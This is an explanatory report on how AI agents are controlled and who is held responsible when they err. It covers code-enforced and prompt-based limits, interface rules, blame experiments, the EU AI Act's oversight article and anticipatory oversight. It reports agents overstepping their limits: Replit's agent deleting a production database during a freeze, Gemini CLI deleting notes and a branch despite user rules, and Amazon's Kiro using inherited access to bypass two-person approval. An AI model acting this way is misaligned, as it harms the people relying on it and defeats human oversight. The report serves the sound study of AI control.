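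The search also missed cases. When Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 cases in all. Yan's counts are even less suited to estimating rates, because one researcher chose and coded well-documented cases and read only a small part of the 1,161 reports that Yan's search had found. Both studies are better evidence of how control can fail than of how often it fails.

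### Limits in code and limits in a prompt

A limit in code works outside the model. When the model proposes a command, the surrounding program compares it with a list of forbidden commands and blocks any match, regardless of the model's reasoning. A limit in a prompt is text that the model reads, along with everything else, before it chooses an action, and no separate program checks whether the action complies. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others."

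Both studies contain examples of the difference. A company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a freeze, but it deleted the company's production database. A Gemini CLI user asked the agent to delete only old notes and to show a list first, but it deleted thousands of current notes, and there was no backup. A commenter on the report pointed out that the user's instruction was ambiguous as well as unenforced.

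Controls enforced by code can fail too. Another Gemini CLI user wrote rules against dangerous commands, and the product listed 14 of them as active. The agent still deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code) twice, because the software didn't apply the rules to shell commands. At Amazon, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to live systems. It took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

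Limits can also block actions that a person wants. In Codex's desktop app, some users had chosen full access and turned off approval requests. A hidden setting then blocked deletions that they had explicitly authorized, and without approval requests they had no way to approve them.

Code could hold every invoice the agent handles that has a delivery date earlier than the order date. If the program had the right dates, that rule would catch the bill for the March chairs even if the agent detected nothing odd, but someone has to think of the rule first. A prompt such as "don't pay anything that looks like a duplicate" covers more situations, including ones nobody foresaw, but it works only when the agent detects the resemblance. A company can sensibly use both, as long as the clerk can tell which one the software enforces.

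### Rules for interfaces and rules for models

Some researchers want governments to require certain controls. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, point out that the law already regulates parts of interfaces, such as the one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. From 22 existing systems, they drew six design patterns that regulators could require of agents:

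| Pattern | What the user gets | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible thoughts, plans and actions** | A step-by-step record of the work | The reasons shown may not be the agent's real ones |
| **Transfer of control** | A way to interrupt the agent and take over | Some actions are already in progress |
| **Watch mode** | The agent handles sensitive pages only under the user's supervision | People may not pay attention |
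| **User-set rules** | Limits on actions and conditions for approval | Rules can be ambiguous |
| **Editable memory** | A way to see, correct and delete what the agent has stored | Companies can bury the option in a menu |
| **Sandbox status** | A sign that the agent is working in an isolated environment, and whether the isolation is holding | Nobody has settled how to measure this |

Feng and colleagues would start with the features that companies have the least reason to offer on their own. For example, many products already show an agent's thoughts, but few show whether its sandbox is intact.

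They also want outside evaluators to check that each control behaves as expected. Yan's incidents suggest that this matters more than the list, since most of those users had some kind of control. Yan proposes that an interface should show where a permission applies, what was finished or unfinished when the agent stopped, and which version of the work a recovery will restore. An evaluator could test this by stopping the invoice agent halfway through its 46 payments and asking a clerk which ones are ready. Neither proposal includes evidence that its requirements would reduce errors.

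Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, sets rules for models that rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

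Training a model to follow such a code could make it more likely to obey a typed "stop" and less likely to look for a way around a block. That limit would still be inside the model, so a company would also need software that can end the process if the model doesn't comply. A model that accepts shutdown also wouldn't solve the problem in Yan's cases, where people had stopped or restarted Codex and couldn't tell which work it had already done.

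## Who is held responsible when an agent errs?

People tend to blame an AI system more when it chose how to do a task, and probably also when it seems human. But an AI system can't pay damages or lose a job, so some person or company has to answer for its errors, even though they may have had little control over them.

Suppose the clerk releases Friday's batch and the company pays for the March chairs twice. Colleagues may say that Nora made a mistake. The clerk, who never opened the match, may not feel responsible. The finance manager will probably still ask the clerk to explain, because the clerk's name is on the release. In law, the company can usually demand the $4,800 back from the supplier, and any claim against the agent's maker depends mostly on the company's contract with the maker. Blame, the feeling of responsibility and the duty to explain can therefore fall on different parties,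 and whoever decided that the agent didn't need to compare dates may bear none of them.

Research on ownership, the sense that a result is "mine," suggests when people feel responsible. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites an experiment in which people felt more ownership of AI-generated text when they had more influence over it, but personalizing the text alone made no difference. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), an attorney said, "I rewrite all communication generated by AI so I own it." A clerk who edits a match would probably feel more responsible for it than one who reads a morning summary, whether or not Nora signs the summary. But ownership and responsibility can differ, since a clerk can regard a match as the agent's work and still accept a duty to check it.

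### From office assistants to AI agents

In the 1990s, researchers began asking whether people mean it when they blame a computer. For *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students about two errors. In one, a computer system gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a program rejected a qualified job applicant. About 21% of the students consistently blamed the computer. It made no detectable difference whether an expert, a low-ranking employee or nobody oversaw the system, though a sample this small could reveal only a large difference.

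When the students blamed the computer, it was nearly always because it had taken part in the events that led to the harm, whereas they usually blamed people for failing to meet a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. A colleague who says "Nora paid it twice" may likewise only be describing what happened. Friedman and Millett still advised designers to show users that a human "who," not a computer "what," is responsible.

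Later experiments tested what makes people blame software more. In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) gave 30 people short stories about Microsoft's Office Assistants. People tended to blame themselves when they asked for help and didn't find it, and to blame the assistant when it gave an unsuitable tip they hadn't asked for, but these differences could be due to chance.

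*Are interface agents scapegoats* (Serenko, 2007), a larger experiment with 202 Office users, found that people blamed assistants more for failures when the assistants were more autonomous. People also gave these assistants more credit for successes, so the assistants were not simply scapegoats. The more autonomous assistants offered advice unprompted instead of waiting in the help menu, which is a difference in timing more than in persona.

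Human-like presentation by itself seems to affect how people assign responsibility. Johnson, Veltri and Hornik (2008), in *Attributions of responsibility toward computing technology*, randomly assigned 391 people to a traditional interface or one with more social cues. People who used the more social interface held the computer more responsible.

The evidence on robots is less consistent. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failure more than a machine-like one. But Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible*, cite another experiment in which people held partners with less apparent agency more responsible. They also warn that giving a robot a gender could affect whom people expect to make amends after an error. The evidence they cite is mostly about liking and politeness,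 not blame, but it is a reason to be cautious about giving an accounts assistant a gendered name such as Nora.

#### Does blaming the AI excuse the company?

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people about AI systems that had done something wrong, such as labeling photos of Black people as gorillas. Each person divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. On average, they assigned 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer and 35% to the company.

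People who saw more of a mind in the AI assigned it a larger share of the responsibility. For each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived mind, the AI's share rose by about 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3. However, the shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI necessarily meant a smaller one for someone else.

Joo then ran experiments in which some participants read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man called Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. Overall, the studies found that seeing a mind in an AI makes people more likely to blame it. The evidence that people then blame the company less is weaker. Scimex's press summary, *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, reports this effect "when asked to distribute blame," a task in which the total is fixed, so more blame for the AI leaves less for others. The same caution applies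 to the managers who gave ALEX-3 more responsibility and themselves less, because they were dividing 100 points.

### When the AI chooses the means

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. They ran five online studies in March with participants from the UK and the US, 50 in the first study and about 160 in each of the others. In every story, someone lost money because of a bank hack. The table shows average ratings from the second study, except for the last row, which is from the fifth.

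| What happened | How far the user caused it | How far the AI caused it | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User told the AI to make money by hacking banks** | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| **User asked for money; AI chose to hack** | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| **AI chose both the goal and the hacking** | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| **User asked for money; a language model planned the hack and an "agentic tool" carried it out** | 25 | 69 (model), 78 (tool) | 28 | 70 (model), 79 (tool) |

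The difference between the blame assigned to the user and to the AI was large in the first row (0.96 standard deviations). In the second and third rows, the difference was moderate (0.48 and 0.44 standard deviations) and in the opposite direction.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal to autonomy. Autonomy explains the AI's ratings well, because the AI carried out the same hack in the first two rows and people blamed it far more when the hack was its own idea. It explains the user's ratings less well, because the user also changed from a criminal to someone making an innocent request. The AI's ratings seem to depend on whether it chose the means, since choosing the goal as well made no further difference.

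The clerk's situation resembles the second row. The company asks the agent to match invoices, and the agent determines how to match each one. If people judge office errors the way they judge bank hacks, they would see the agent as the main cause even if it had no name.

The label "agentic tool" probably explains little of why people rated the tool as more causal and more to blame than the language model, since the tool also carried out the theft and acted last in the chain. To test the label's effect, researchers would have to keep the actions the same and change only the name.

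Splitting the AI into two parts had a more striking effect on the blame assigned to the user, which fell from 50 to 28 although the request was the same. The two figures come from participants in different studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. But the drop suggests that people could also be held less responsible when a plain background system errs, if the company describes it as a "matching engine" that feeds a "payment module."

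People still judged humans more harshly than AI in the same role. In the third study, when an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack, blame for the human was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. Blame for the innocent instruction was 50 when it came from a human and about 26 when it came from an AI. In the fourth study, adding a developer who had neglected safety lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

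### When the AI can't take any of the fault

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court has to divide fault among people and organizations. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the AI's share of the fault. In November, they had 199 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents, producing 398 sets of answers.

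In one case, two business owners shared a server. One asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and the system deleted the other's data without asking, causing a $100,000 loss. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI couldn't bear fault and divided the fault again.

About 36% of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. What they did with that share afterwards varied. Three people who judged a case about a leaked book manuscript started from identical answers:

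| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI | Most the victim could recover of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer, all three** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| **Second answer, person A** | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| **Second answer, person B** | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| **Second answer, person C** | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

The last column assumes the common rule that a victim's compensation falls in proportion to their own fault. Person A gave the AI's whole share to the company that deployed it, and person B divided it among everyone else in proportion to their existing fault. Person C cut the company's share and put more on the victim and the user.

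Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or user instead of the company. By the strictest standard, under which the company should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked in 71 of 97 sets of answers (73%). But that count includes person B, who only kept the other parties' shares in proportion. After allowing for proportional shifts like this, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame toward victims and users, though some of the jurors may have changed their minds about the case.

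The experiment doesn't show that a persona causes this. People who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day assigned only slightly more fault to the AI in the stories, and the difference could be due to chance. The AI in the stories also had no human-like character.

Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless deployers and users each liable for the victim's full remaining compensation, so that a victim could collect from the deployer if the user had no money. This wouldn't help where jurors had shifted the fault to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues also discuss treating an AI system legally as its deployer's employee, which would make the deployer liable for the system's whole share of the fault. Calling an agent an employee could therefore increase the deployer's responsibility in court, even though it may make managers feel less responsible for the agent's work.

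### The moral crumple zone and the scapegoat

The person closest to a failure can be blamed for a system they barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

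The clerk is in this position every Friday, when the company expects one person to catch errors among 46 payments the agent has marked "matched." If a duplicate gets through, the record shows who released it but may not show who wrote the matching rules or decided how many payments one clerk could check.

A named agent creates the opposite risk, that people blame Nora and nobody asks about the rules. Both can happen after the same error, as when colleagues joke about Nora's mistake while the clerk receives a formal warning. Either way, the manager who approved the rules avoids attention.

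Users of a background system without a persona are less likely to know who made a decision, because they see a status and not the choices behind it. When an agent has a persona, users are more likely to think the agent itself made the decision. An overnight agent called Nora carries both risks, but none of these experiments varied persona and background work together, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

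Asking the clerk to approve every step still leaves the clerk at risk, because it creates 48 records of the clerk's approval, and people often approve actions they should refuse. This would make the clerk easier to hold to account but not much better at catching errors.

A company could follow Friedman and Millett's advice by putting people's names beside the decisions they made. The row for the chairs might show that the finance manager approved the matching rule in January, that the agent applied it in June, and that the clerk released the payment without opening the invoice. An investigator could then examine the rule and its approval as well as the clerk's actions.

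### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
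- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally set these rules to take effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The high-risk category includes screening job applicants and judging people's creditworthiness, so it almost certainly doesn't include an agent that matches invoices.

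Article 14 is mainly about noticing and correcting errors, and it doesn't settle who is liable for an error that the overseer misses. The requirements for competence and authority offer some protection against the moral crumple zone, because a company that assigns an untrained clerk to watch a high-risk system has failed in its own duty.

### Oversight before the agent acts

In September 2026, Baum, Kiener and colleagues argued in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people have to do much of their oversight before an agent starts. If they review every action, they lose the benefit of delegating, but if they only check overall results, they may find harm too late.

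Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar. Over a week, though, it turns down mostly students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader might approve each refusal but would object to the pattern.

Baum and colleagues would have the leader write down the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which commitments should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent works within those limits. Afterwards, the leader reads the record for patterns and revises the instructions, perhaps to protect time for students. The leader intervenes live only in situations that the instructions identify in advance.

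On this account, the person who sets the limits owes an explanation for any harm their role required them to guard against. This holds even if they couldn't have foreseen the harm, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. They aren't necessarily to blame, since they may be able to show that the limits were reasonable. If the software failed to follow the limits, its provider owes an explanation too. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that one party's responsibility reduces another's. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments seem to have judged differently, holding the user less responsible once a developer was involved.

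Under this account, the finance manager would be questioned about the chairs before the clerk, and would have to explain why the rules didn't compare dates. That seems fairer than starting with whoever clicked Release. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person supervising agents and leave out institutions and shared oversight, so it doesn't cover even a small accounts department with a manager and a clerk.

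The best objection is that setting limits in advance can create an illusion of control. A company could write careful instructions, hold regular reviews and keep complete records while nobody really checks the agent's work. Baum and colleagues call this danger "oversight theatre." They concede that their requirements don't prevent the pretense, but argue that they make it easier to detect.

Silent defects strengthen the objection, because the method relies on later inspection to find what the rules missed. The finance manager won't find the duplicate without checking some of the original invoices as well as the agent's list.

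People may also be reluctant to decide in advance, as Yan's permission experiment suggested.

Baum and colleagues accept that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent needs these conditions and current technology can't meet them, companies should wait to deploy the agent. They think the record of agents already in use suggests that the technology doesn't yet meet them.
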